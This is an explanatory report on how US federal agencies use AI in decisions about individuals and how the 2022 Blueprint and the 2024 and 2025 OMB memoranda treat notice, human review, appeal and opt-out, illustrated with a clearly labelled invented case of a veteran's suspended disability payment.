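# Notice, human review, appeal and opt-out for people affected by federal AI decisions

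## How AI enters federal decisions about people

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) when they make decisions about individual people, such as whether to grant a disability benefit, which claims to check for fraud, and whether a traveller is the person shown in a passport. Often an employee still makes the final decision, using information from the AI. Since 2022 the White House has proposed four protections for the people these decisions affect, and since 2024 it has instructed agencies to provide some of them for some uses of AI.

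Notice, human review, appeal and opt-out apply at different times. An opt-out lets a person choose a human process instead of the AI one, so it is most useful before the decision. Notice means telling people that an agency uses AI. It can come before a decision as a general announcement, during it when a person meets the system, or afterwards when AI has contributed to a decision against that person. In human review, a person re-examines an individual case after AI has affected it, usually once the decision has gone wrong. An appeal lets the affected person contest a decision after it is made, and can result in a change to it. Separately, human oversight means that agency staff supervise an AI system while it is in use, whether or not anyone has complained.

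### OMB and its memoranda

The instructions come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) describes OMB as the executive branch office that carries out the President's policies for the internal operations of the federal government. OMB works on budgets and legislation and also oversees how agencies manage themselves, much of it through memoranda, which are written instructions to agency heads. Two memoranda deal with AI. OMB issued M-24-10 (the "2024 memorandum") on 28 March 2024 and replaced it with M-25-21 (the "2025 memorandum") on 3 April 2025. Each contains minimum practices, which are safeguards that an agency must have in place for certain uses of AI or else stop using the AI.

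A memorandum of this kind is neither a statute nor a regulation. Congress does not vote on it, and OMB does not put it through the formal process by which agencies make rules for people and companies outside government. But Congress does require OMB to issue guidance. According to Friedler and Selbst, the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to write guidance for agencies on AI, and a second act in 2022 repeated the requirement. Because Congress left most of the content to OMB, a new administration could rewrite the first memorandum barely a year after it was issued.

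Agencies must follow the 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Russell Vought signed it as director of the Office of Management and Budget and addressed it to the heads of all executive departments and agencies, including the independent regulators. It covers AI that agencies buy as well as AI that they build. It does not cover AI inside national security systems, and the intelligence agencies need not follow its minimum practices.

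In a footnote, Vought stated that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public." An agency that skips a safeguard answers to OMB, but the person who went without the safeguard cannot cite the memorandum as the source of a legal right and has to look for one in other law.

### Chief AI Officers, use cases and the inventory

Vought also required every agency head to keep or name a Chief AI Officer within 60 days. An agency may give the title to its chief information officer or a similar existing official, provided that person has significant expertise in AI. At the larger agencies, the officer must hold senior executive rank or its equivalent. The officer maintains the agency's list of AI uses, sets up the process for deciding which uses need the minimum practices, and oversees compliance. The officer can also grant a written waiver exempting a particular use from a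 particular practice, but may not delegate that power to a lower-ranking official.

The same officer has to promote the adoption of AI across the agency. The two duties could conflict, for instance when a safeguard would delay a system that managers want. The officer's job concerns systems, and a person with a complaint about one decision will normally deal with someone else.

The rules apply to each use of AI separately. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines an AI use case as the specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve its decisions or provide the public with a particular benefit. Because the definition depends on purpose, a program that reads documents might be one use case when it sorts an agency's mail and another when it extracts medical evidence from a benefit claim, and only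 the second might call for safeguards.

Each year an agency must compile a list of its AI uses, called the AI use case inventory, send it to OMB and post a public version on its website. For each use, the agency fills in a form with the problem it wants the AI to solve, the system's outputs and the stage of development. It must also state whether the use is high-impact, because the minimum practices apply to high-impact uses. OMB lets agencies report twenty kinds of everyday office AI, such as email sorting and meeting transcription, as a group unless a particular use is high-impact. An inventory may now appear under another name. The Social Security Administration's web page *Super intelligence at Social Security* uses "super intelligence" for AI and "SI use case inventory" for the list.

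Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the 2025 inventory contains 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, of which 1,818, or about half, were in deployment or in a pilot. Much of the rest consists of plans, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the share of retired uses at roughly 9%.

Estimates of how fast the number is growing differ. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) calculated a rise of 105%, from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found a rise of 69%, which implies a 2024 total above 2,100. Under either count, some of the increase comes from changes in reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but a NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed its reporting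 and that its actual use had not changed in any major way.

Most of the 3,611 have little to do with decisions about individuals, but a good number come close. Brookings sorted the entries of several agencies by purpose:

| Agency | Purpose | Use cases | Share of the agency's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security Administration | Service delivery and benefits processing | 17 | 52% |
| Department of Homeland Security | Law enforcement | 86 | 36% |
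| Department of Justice | Law enforcement | 170 | 54% |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Health and medical services | 89 | 20% |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Health and medical services | 166 | 45% |

These rows add up to 528 uses, about one in seven of the total. The figure is only a rough guide, because a tool for law enforcement or medicine may not affect any identifiable person, and other agencies have relevant uses too. Agencies also report their own uses, and the inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and, as Brookings notes, any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort launched in 2025. The inventory counts each use once, however many people it affects, so a model that screens every application to a national benefit programme is a single entry.

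### Scores, flags, matches and drafts

AI usually reaches a person through some intermediate product that an employee, or another computer system, then acts on.

Scoring models rank people or cases. One such model screens applications for Social Security disability benefits to find cases where approval is highly likely and the medical evidence is easy to obtain. Social Security Administration (2024), in an earlier inventory, explained that the model bases its scores on the application forms of millions of past applicants, and that staff use the results to move the strongest cases forward. A low score leaves an application in the ordinary queue but does not deny the benefit, and the applicant may never learn that a model affected the wait. Scoring models can be simple. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) sorts its patients by risk with logistic regression, a long-established statistical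 method for estimating probabilities, and Friedler and Selbst point out that the OMB definition of AI deliberately includes such models.

A flag marks one case as suspicious. Social Security's fraud office runs analytics on new claims, and its earlier inventory included a model that picks out high-risk online claims for staff to check. Social Security Administration's *Temporary Instructions for Anomalous Claims Identity Proofing Requirement*, in the version of April 2025, set out what staff should do when the analytics marked a claim as "anomalous":

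1. Staff mail a notice to the address on the application and wait 15 days, or 50 if the claim comes from abroad.
2. If nobody responds, they report a potential violation and close the claim.
3. A claimant in the United States who calls to confirm the claim must normally prove their identity in person at a local office within 30 days, though managers can make an exception for hardship.
4. If payments have already begun and the claimant does not appear in time, staff suspend them and send a notice with appeal rights.

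The flag alone does not decide the claim, but it shifts the work onto the claimant. An honest person who misses the letter can lose the claim.

Fraud checks can also delay benefits for people they never flag. In 2025, Social Security held telephone claims for three days to check them for fraud. Government Executive (2025) reported that, according to an internal agency document from that May, the checks had found two claims with a high probability of fraud among more than 110,000. The checks flagged fewer than 1% of claims, but the hold delayed payments and benefits more widely.

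A match is a judgement that two records belong to the same person. The Department of Homeland Security uses face recognition to compare travellers with their passports. Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems* describes this task as traditionally manual. The department's immigration and border agents also have a phone app, Mobile Fortify, which checks faces and fingerprints against agency records to help verify people's identities. FedScoop found the app in the department's 2025 inventory, with a start date of May 2025. A match can affect someone faster than a score or a fraud flag because the person is often standing in front of the officer who receives the result. The officer may act before anyone can send a letter or open a file.

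A draft is text or evidence that software prepares for an employee to use. Some veterans' claims need a memo on the veteran's exposure to toxic chemicals, which can take staff 30 to 60 minutes by hand. VA now uses machine learning to fill in parts of it. A VA spokesman told Nextgov/FCW that this speeds up the work and "does not make any decisions about the claims" (*VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing*, 2026). Another VA tool, Automated Decision Support, retrieves evidence for claims staff. Automating this step is attractive because gathering and digesting evidence took up about 86% of the time a claim was pending, according to a former VA automation director who spoke to The War Horse, a news site on military affairs.

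A VA official told a House subcommittee in 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that, according to VA staff, an automated tool for speeding up claims review makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Both accounts can be true, because an employee who makes the decision may still get it wrong if the file is incomplete.

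Some automation falls outside the AI rules because Vought excluded from the definition of AI any system that follows only rules written by people. Task & Purpose, a military news site, cited an inspector general's findings in reporting that VA has a tool for survivors' benefits that scans death certificates and claim forms, applies coded rules and generates decisions. Whether the tool counts as AI may depend on how it reads the documents. A widow cannot tell from the decision letter whether it does, and this would matter little to her if the decision were wrong.

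### A running example: the suspended payment

The following sections return to one invented case. A veteran in Minnesota receives monthly disability compensation from VA for post-traumatic stress. The claim is honest and rests on a medical questionnaire that a psychologist in Texas completed after a series of video appointments. An AI screening system flags the claim as possible fraud, largely because the psychologist's address is so far from the veteran's. A VA employee sees the flag and suspends the payment. VA then tells the veteran by letter that it has stopped the payment while it looks into possible fraud, but the letter does not mention AI.

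VA has announced nothing that works like this. It is developing a tool to look for fraud in disability questionnaires, and Kime (2026) reported in *VA's review of disability claims for fraud won't include past filings* that the tool targets companies that pose as medical providers or overcharge veterans for filing claims. VA's spokesman told Task & Purpose that it is "not an AI tool" and that no veteran will lose benefits because of it (*VA responds to worries about new focus on 'telltale signs' of fraud*). In June 2026 VA told Small Wars Journal that the tool was still in development and relied on manual data entry. The AI system and the suspended payment in the invented case are made up, but most of its other details come from the debate over that tool. A VA official had named an examiner's address more than 100 miles from the veteran's home as a warning sign. Andrew Tangen, who heads an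 association of county veterans' officers, objected that many mental health providers now work remotely. He gave Task & Purpose the example of a veteran in Minnesota with post-traumatic stress who uses a provider in Texas.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid more than $195 billion in disability compensation to over 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025, according to VA figures cited by GAO, the audit office of Congress. In a programme of that size, even a very low rate of false flags would affect thousands of people.

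The veteran would probably first ask why the money stopped. A useful answer would include the part that AI played and the fact that triggered the flag. If the veteran knows that the distance between two addresses caused the problem, they can explain it and send in the appointment records. The veteran would also want to know whether the employee examined the file before suspending the payment or simply acted on the flag. They would then need to get a person with the authority to restore the payment to look at the evidence, contest the suspension formally if that person refuses, and recover the missed months of payments. The veteran may also want a human to handle the next check from the start, since the psychologist will still be in Texas. The veteran needs an answer quickly because the rent is due, and even a correct answer would be a poor one if it took a year.

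## From the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights to the 2025 memorandum

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper from October 2022, includes most of what the veteran in that example needs. It contains five principles for automated systems. The first three deal with safety, discrimination and privacy. The fourth is "Notice and Explanation". The fifth, "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback", covers opt-out, human review and appeal.

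The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President on science, wrote the Blueprint after a year of public consultation. Few of the ideas were new, and Friedler and Selbst trace them through about a decade of work by civil rights groups, researchers, companies and governments. They cite a 2019 analysis of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, more than half of which included transparency and responsibility. In December 2020, President Trump had issued nine principles for federal agencies in Executive Order 13960, including "Transparent" and "Accountable". OSTP mostly added detail, in a technical companion describing what a system would need to meet each principle.

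### What the Blueprint expected

The Blueprint applies to any automated system, whether or not it uses AI, that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services, because OSTP reasoned that less sophisticated tools can do the same harm. Its examples include fraud detection algorithms and systems that collate information for officials who decide benefit claims. The Blueprint would cover VA's rule-based tool for survivors' benefits even if OMB's definition of AI does not.

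Under the notice principle, a person should know that an automated system is in use and understand how and why it contributed to the outcome, even if it was not the only factor. In the companion, OSTP expected notice before or during a person's contact with the system, and an explanation with the decision or soon afterwards. The notice should name the organisation using the system and those that designed its parts. The explanation should suit its purpose, so someone preparing an appeal might get a different one from someone who wants general information. Where the stakes are high, OSTP wanted organisations to use only models whose full behaviour they can explain in advance. That standard would probably rule out most modern machine learning, including large language models.

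OSTP called notice a prerequisite for the other protections. In one of its examples, a lawyer represented an older client with disabilities who had lost home care funded by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The lawyer could contest the loss but could not work out the reason for it until a witness mentioned in court that the state had recently adopted a new algorithm to determine eligibility.

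The principle on human alternatives gives less detail about when a person may opt out of an automated system. People should be able to opt out "where appropriate", which depends on what they can reasonably expect in a given setting. OSTP added that opting out should be convenient and that nobody should be disadvantaged for it.

The companion sets stricter expectations for what should happen after a mistake. If a reviewer overrules the system, the organisation should enter the new decision throughout the system, undo the consequences of the old one, and take steps to prevent the same error. The veteran would then receive the missed months of payments as well as the next one, and some assurance that the psychologist's Texas address will not trigger another flag. OSTP also expected organisations to publish how many people asked for a review and how long they waited, including the longest waits.

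OSTP considered speed most important where a system can impose an immediate financial penalty, such as withholding wages. In those cases, human review should be available at once or, where possible, before the harm occurs. OSTP had in mind an unemployment insurance system that wrongly flagged people as fraudulent because of small discrepancies in their files. They lost wages and tax refunds without any chance to explain themselves to a person. Suspending a disability payment causes a similar harm, so under OSTP's approach a person should, if possible, properly review the veteran's file before the payments stop.

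In a disclaimer, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) described the Blueprint as "non-binding" and stated that it was not US government policy. The disclaimer added that law enforcement agencies might need to adjust or withhold notice to protect their sources and methods. Officials presented the document as a call to action, and The Columbian's *White House unveils artificial intelligence bill of rights* reported that it set out no specific enforcement actions. At the launch, OSTP suggested that policymakers could write the Blueprint's measures into law or use them to develop guidance. Congress did not write them into a general law, and the White House turned to guidance a year later.

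### Executive Order 14110 and the first draft

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and it was published two days later (Federal Register, 2023). AI had become a much larger political issue since ChatGPT appeared, the month after the Blueprint. The order gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance with minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. It listed practices for OMB to include "where appropriate", drawn from the Blueprint and from a risk management framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Two of them concern the people affected by AI decisions: "providing notice of the use of AI" and "granting human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions made using AI."

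The list does not mention an opt-out. OMB took the opt-out from the Blueprint without a specific instruction from the President, which may help explain why OMB later gave it more exceptions than any other protection.

The NIST framework lets each organisation decide how much risk it will accept, so an agency with a high tolerance for risk could follow it and do very little. As Friedler and Selbst point out, OMB instead followed the Blueprint and specified the effects on people that agencies have to guard against. The Blueprint's wording on a "fallback and escalation" process for people who want to contest a system's effects also appears almost unchanged in OMB's remedy clause.

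The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released a full draft two days after Biden signed the order, so it had clearly begun work beforehand. The draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, was a 26-page proposed memorandum from OMB's director, Shalanda Young. OMB took public comments from 2 November to 5 December 2023 and received 208 written submissions. It responded to them on 28 March 2024, the last of the 150 days the order allowed, and issued the final memorandum the same day.

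The Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) reports that commenters disagreed over notice. Some wanted stricter or more detailed requirements, including fuller notice before an agency uses AI that affects rights or safety. Others thought the draft requirements were already too demanding for agencies. OMB answered that government decisions vary too widely for a "one-size-fits-all notice requirement".

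The answer is partly right, because a traveller at a face scanner and a claimant waiting for a letter cannot receive notice in the same form. But different forms of notice can share the same minimum content, and OMB later specified some of that content for adverse decisions.

Other commenters worried that an agency could waive OMB's notice practice and then consider itself exempt from the notice that the Constitution or a statute requires. OMB replied that its practices add to existing law and cannot displace it. Commenters also thought that Chief AI Officers would have too much discretion over waivers, and some wanted to abolish waivers. OMB kept waivers but required the officers to certify each one annually and to publish a summary with the reasons.

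OMB conceded less on two other points. Commenters asked it to tie agency budgets to compliance, but it declined to commit in advance to that or any similar penalty. They also asked it to include automated decision systems expressly in the definition of AI. OMB refused because some of those systems do not use AI, although the memorandum covers those that do. The memorandum therefore gave no protection to a person wrongly refused a benefit by a rule-based program, although the Blueprint's principles supported such protection.

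### What OMB changed before the final version

In the 2024 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget strengthened some of the draft's protections and weakened others.

The final version strengthened the provision on general notice. Under the draft, an agency's inventory entry served as notice to the public, and agencies "should", when practicable, link to it in places where people would encounter the AI. The final version required agencies to give reasonable and timely notice to people who interact with a service that relies on AI and are likely to be affected by it. In a footnote, OMB added that the notice should, wherever feasible, come before the AI takes an action that significantly affects the person.

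OMB removed the words "where practicable" from the duty to notify individuals, which left agencies less room to decline, but it also narrowed the circumstances that required notice. The draft required notice whenever AI "meaningfully influences the outcome" of a decision about a particular person, while the final version required it when the use of AI "results in an adverse decision or action". Agencies therefore no longer had to notify people whose claims succeeded with the help of AI, though this does those people little harm. Refusals in which AI was one of several factors are harder cases, because an agency might accept that AI influenced the refusal but deny that the refusal resulted from it.

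OMB did make the notice more useful to someone who wants to object, by requiring it to include a way to contact the agency and, where applicable, information about the right to appeal. OMB also added a second example of an adverse decision, a transaction that an agency deems fraudulent, which is similar to the veteran's case.

The draft "strongly encouraged" agencies to provide explanations, but OMB's final text only required them to meet any existing obligations to explain. OMB acknowledged that it may not be technically feasible to explain exactly how a machine learning system reached its conclusion, and suggested describing the data, the system's design and the setting in which the agency used it. OSTP had wanted only fully transparent models used for high-stakes decisions, whereas OMB was prepared to let agencies use opaque models and describe them in general terms.

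The remedy clause became weaker between the draft and the final version. OMB's draft required agencies to provide timely human consideration to anyone who wanted to contest the AI's effects, unless law or government-wide guidance prevented it. The final clause opened with "where practicable" and offered a potential remedy "if appropriate". It also allowed agencies to offer no appeal where one was impracticable, though they still had to create some other form of human oversight. Agencies could use their existing appeal processes. This made the duty much easier to meet at a department such as VA, which has long handled appeals, and made the quality of the protection depend heavily on the existing process.

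OMB softened the rule on human oversight too. The draft advised agencies not to let AI intervene directly in high-risk decisions without appropriate human consideration. The final version required each agency to identify which decisions needed extra oversight, and to build in a fail-safe for cases where nobody could step in quickly enough.

The final text weakened the opt-out most. The draft required one wherever people reasonably expected an alternative, or where the lack of an alternative would limit access or cause unwarranted harm. The final text only describes an opt-out as "especially critical" in those circumstances. Agencies did not have to offer one for AI used solely against fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or in criminal investigations. Chief AI Officers could also waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair, or if the opt-out would impose undue hardship on the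 agency. The veteran would have had no opt-out even in 2024, because the system that flagged the claim looks only for fraud.

The draft's rules for rights-impacting AI covered systems whose output serves as "a basis" for a significant decision. OMB changed this to "a principal basis", which affected several of these clauses.

OMB also moved the deadline from 1 August to 1 December 2024 and allowed agencies to request an extension of up to one year. The duties to notify individuals and offer an opt-out had been in force for seven weeks when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. They lasted about four months in total, and less at any agency with an extension, which is too short a period to show whether they worked.

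### The 2025 replacement

Trump revoked Order 14110 on that first day through Executive Order 14148, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The 2024 memorandum remained in effect for the time being, since OMB had also relied on the two acts of Congress that required it to issue guidance. But the revocation ended the presidential instruction to require notice and human consideration.

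Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which gave OMB sixty days to revise the memorandum. The revision had to fit a new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. In March 2025, civil-society groups wrote to OMB asking it to keep the existing safeguards. OMB issued the replacement on 3 April, ten days after the deadline, and kept some of those safeguards.

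Vought's 2025 memorandum kept human oversight, human review and appeal among the minimum practices. Where appropriate, agencies must have a person promptly review cases affected by AI and must let the individual appeal any harm. They may still adapt an existing process, and they should avoid burdening the individual unnecessarily. The clause is broader in one respect than its predecessor, which applied only to rights-impacting AI. The memorandum merged that category with safety-impacting AI, so the clause also covers people affected by safety-impacting systems.

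In other respects the text requires less. An agency that cannot offer an appeal no longer has a specific duty to create another form of oversight, although the general duty of human oversight remains. Agencies must still train the staff who use AI, but the training clause no longer mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. This bias affects whether an employee who receives a fraud flag will examine the file or simply act on the flag.

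The 2025 memorandum dropped the duty to notify individuals after an adverse decision and the general opt-out. Agencies also no longer have to tell people, when they interact with a service, that it relies on AI. The public inventory remains, but the veteran would have to think of searching VA's list for a fraud tool to learn that AI may have played a part, and would still not know whether the tool had flagged this claim.

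Notice and opt-out do survive in one place, the exemption for pilot programmes. Vought exempted pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices, on certain conditions. One condition is that people who may interact with the AI can, when possible, opt into and out of the pilot, with enough notice to make an informed decision. A person may therefore have a better chance of notice and a choice during a pilot than after the agency has put the system to full use.

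Another remnant appears in the memorandum's list of things that can make AI risky, which includes using AI where people reasonably expect a human to be primarily responsible for the decision. In 2024, this sort of expectation was a main reason for offering an opt-out. Agencies can now consider it when they assess risk, but it does not trigger any particular safeguard.

The table below compares the three texts. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they had implemented the practices in the last column.

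| Protection | Blueprint (2022), not binding | 2024 memorandum, binding on agencies | 2025 memorandum, binding on agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Before or during contact with the system, with an explanation at the time of the decision or soon after | Plain-language inventory entry; notice to people using a service that relies on AI; individual notice of an adverse decision | Public inventory; individual notice only in exempt pilots, when possible |
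| Human review | Timely, and immediate or in advance for time-critical systems | Timely, where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | Timely, when appropriate, for all high-impact AI |
| Appeal | Part of human review; a successful challenge should also undo the consequences of the old decision | Through a new or existing process, where practicable; other human oversight if no appeal is possible | Through a new or existing process, when appropriate |
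| Opt-out | Where appropriate, in light of reasonable expectations | Where practicable; no duty for AI used solely on fraud, cybersecurity or criminal investigation; open to waiver on extra grounds | Only in exempt pilots, when possible |

Two further memoranda cover how agencies buy AI, but neither restores what the 2025 memorandum dropped. OMB issued M-25-22 in April 2025, on the same day as the main memorandum. It requires contracts for high-impact uses to ensure compliance with the minimum practices but, as Friedler and Selbst explain, refers back to the main memorandum for the practices themselves. It therefore cannot add a protection that the main memorandum lacks. M-26-04, from December 2025, sets conditions of truthfulness and ideological neutrality for the large language models that agencies buy. Those conditions apply to the answers a model gives and do not require an agency to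 tell a claimant that AI contributed to a refusal, or to offer a human process instead.

### Why notice and opt-out went

Vought gave his reasons in general terms. He wanted agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach" and to adopt AI faster, with less bureaucracy and better value for taxpayers. He wanted risk management to be proportionate to the expected risk, and OMB to impose only the minimum number of requirements needed for trustworthy use, in a form that agencies could understand and carry out. He also directed agencies to maintain strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. He did not explain why individual notice and the opt-out exceeded that minimum.

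That case is easier to make for the opt-out than for notice. An agency that offers an opt-out has to keep staff and procedures for a parallel human process, which is a significant burden if the AI was meant to save staff time. Notice seems to require less work, since VA already writes to the veteran about the suspension and could add a sentence about the AI system. But the agency would also have to record which decisions its AI systems had contributed to, which may be hard where several tools feed into one file.

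Friedler and Selbst see the cuts as part of a move towards risk regulation, by which they mean managing the dangers of AI systems through assessment, testing and monitoring, with less attention to the harms and rights of individuals. Their evidence includes the removal of notice and opt-out, and the merger of the rights and safety categories into one that resembles the "high-risk" category in the European Union's AI Act. They also find less concern with discrimination, since the words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear in the memorandum.

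Even so, Friedler and Selbst are most struck by how much stayed the same. The definition of AI did not change. Agencies still have Chief AI Officers and inventories, and must still stop using a covered system that lacks the minimum practices. Friedler and Selbst partly attribute this to law and personnel, since Order 13960 and the two statutes remained in force and some officials had served in earlier administrations. They also argue that any government of this size needs roughly this kind of instructions, concrete enough for an agency to follow and general enough to fit thousands of uses.

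Friedler co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to the 2024 memorandum, so she has some reason to look for their legacy in its 2025 replacement. But anyone can check the parallels in the texts, and the case for continuity in the main structure is strong.

Human review and appeal are forms of individual redress, and Vought kept both, so their claim that removing notice and opt-out indicates a shift away from any individual right or redress needs more qualification. He removed the option to avoid the AI and the information that would help a person use a review well. OSTP's point about notice as a prerequisite applies here. The veteran can still contest the suspension, but if he or she doesn't know about the AI system, he or she would have no reason to ask what triggered the flag or whether anyone had checked it.

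A government can regulate by risk and still require notice. Friedler and Selbst describe a Canadian alternative in which an agency answers a questionnaire about a planned system and receives a risk score. The score sets the system's tier, and higher tiers bring stricter requirements, including those on notice, explanation and human oversight. OMB could have kept individual notice for the most serious uses and still called the result proportionate.

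OMB cut the text by a third, from 34 pages and about 14,700 words in the 2024 memorandum to 25 pages and about 9,700 words in its replacement. Friedler and Selbst think that brevity was probably an aim in itself, and they acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a missing passage reflects a change of policy. For example, OMB shortened the instructions on how an agency should measure the expected benefits of AI, but agencies had already had a year to learn from the longer version and may continue to measure benefits much as before.

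However, brevity is a poor explanation for the loss of notice and opt-out. Each was a separate practice under its own heading, and Friedler and Selbst themselves call the removal "targeted". The pilot exemption has no counterpart among the exclusions in the 2024 memorandum, so OMB wrote it new in 2025, and included both notice and an opt-out. OMB evidently had both protections in mind and decided to confine them to pilots.

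## The principal basis test: which decisions carry the protections

Human review and appeal, the two protections that OMB kept in 2025, apply only to high-impact AI. If an agency decides, before looking at any individual's case, that a use is not high-impact, the 2025 memorandum does not require it to offer either protection to the people affected. The agency can also skip testing, impact assessment and monitoring, which make up most of the other minimum practices.

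### What makes a use high-impact

Under Vought's definition, AI is high-impact if it meets two conditions. Its output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision or action must have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These interests include civil rights and privacy; access to employment, housing and credit; access to critical government services; and human health and safety.

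When an agency refuses a benefit, turns down a job applicant or detains a traveller, few people would deny that the effect is significant, so the dispute is usually about how much the AI contributed to the decision. The Blueprint avoided that dispute because it required only that a system have the potential to meaningfully affect people. It would cover a model that only influenced an official, if that influence could change the result. Under OMB's definition, the same model may fall outside the rules because another factor carried more weight.

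Neither memorandum defines "principal basis". The phrase "a principal basis" implies that a decision can have more than one, so an AI score could count alongside a medical report or an interview. The "a" is easy to miss, and Brookings quotes the test as "the principal basis". An agency that read it that way would exclude many systems that the actual wording covers.

Vought clarified in a footnote that AI can be part of a process in a sensitive area without being high-impact, if its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision. But he added in the main text that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". An agency therefore has to work out how the output is used, because neither the subject of the decision nor an employee's signature on it is enough to determine whether the AI is high-impact. Later in the memorandum, Vought described risks that arise even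 when AI "merely informs" a decision. OMB evidently accepts that advisory systems can do harm, but it requires safeguards for only some of them.

### Presumed categories

OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used for certain listed purposes. The 2025 list has fifteen categories, including applications for federal benefits, continued eligibility for them, detection of fraud against government services, biometric identification by law enforcement, risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country, and federal hiring. Most of the systems described so far fit at least one category.

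The wording that triggers the presumption has become narrower. In its draft, OMB (2023) presumed that AI affected rights if an agency used it to "control or meaningfully influence" a listed decision. The final 2024 version changed "meaningfully" to "significantly". Under that wording, a fraud model that strongly influenced staff decisions was presumptively covered, and the agency had to make the case for excluding it. The 2025 list applies to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in a listed category.

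Read literally, the new wording is close to circular. The presumption applies only after an agency has found that the output is a principal basis for the decision, and it then establishes only that the decision is significant, which was rarely in doubt. Agencies have read the list more generously, presuming that a use in a listed category is high-impact and then asking whether the facts rebut the presumption. The new wording narrowed the presumption but did not introduce the principal basis test, which was already in the 2024 definition, although Brookings describes the change as a switch from "significantly influence" to "principal basis".

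Agencies can also rebut the presumption more easily than before. In 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) let only the Chief AI Officer make this determination. The officer had to document a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, and report to OMB within 30 days. Now any "appropriate agency official" can make the determination and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the determination and must give it to OMB on request. Agencies must still publish a summary of each determination and the reasons for it, although OMB's reporting guidance for 2025 has a section on publishing waivers but none on publishing determinations.

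The current list omits some purposes that were in the 2024 version, including choosing whom to audit financially, detecting emotion or deception, and making recommendations about child custody. An agency may still conclude that such a use meets the definition, but it no longer starts by presuming so.

### Waivers and exclusions

An agency that seeks a waiver, rather than determining that a use is not high-impact, accepts that the use is high-impact and asks to be excused from one or more practices, which could include human review and appeal. The Chief AI Officer must find, from a written risk assessment, that the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies had to publish summaries of their waivers by 3 April 2026. They must also publish how many uses have waivers and how many requirements are waived for each, even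 for systems they leave out of the public inventory.

A determination that an AI output is not a principal basis for a decision removes all the minimum practices at once, and the official who makes the determination does not have to show that any of them would do harm. An agency that wants to avoid an appeal process therefore has good reason to prefer a determination to a waiver, if it can plausibly argue for one.

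The test does not apply to AI in the intelligence agencies or in national security systems. Commenters on the 2023 draft worried that an agency could exempt a law enforcement or immigration system by citing a slight national security purpose. The Office of Management and Budget replied that President Biden's order required the exclusion and that federal law limits which systems qualify. President Trump has since revoked that order, but his budget director, Russell Vought, kept the exclusion. A person stopped by an officer because of an AI alert may have no way of knowing whether the alert came from an excluded system.

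OMB also declined in 2024 to extend the practices to state and local governments that run federally funded programmes. Neither memorandum would have helped the client in the Blueprint's Medicaid example, because a state had adopted the algorithm. The protections do not depend on citizenship. When a commenter asked for express protection regardless of immigration status, OMB answered that it was regulating what agencies do and had deliberately not limited the memorandum by who is affected.

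### OPM's argument about hiring

The fullest official account of the principal basis test concerns federal hiring. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets hiring policy for the government. On 27 August 2026, its director, Scott Kupor, sent agencies a memorandum, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), urging them to adopt AI throughout hiring and explaining why many common uses would generally not be high-impact. The government wants to cut the average time to hire to 80 days, from the current 87 reported in OPM's post *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. In the same post, OPM complained that agencies were "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard.

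Kupor's argument runs as follows:

1. A use of AI is high-impact only if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect, such as the rejection of an applicant.
2. An output is a principal basis if it supplies the justification for the decision. The agency has to judge this from what happens in the documented workflow, whoever formally approves the result.
3. When an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the AI-assisted work, that review supplies the justification.
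4. The AI output is therefore generally not a principal basis, and the use is generally not high-impact.

The argument depends on reading "basis" as "justification". That is a fair reading, since officials have to be able to give reasons for their decisions. But the basis of a decision can also mean whatever caused it, which may differ from the justification. Suppose an AI tool summarises 300 applications and leaves a year of relevant experience out of one summary. An official who reads the summary and glances at the file may reject that applicant with a justification that cites only genuine documents, even though the applicant might have got through without the AI's omission.

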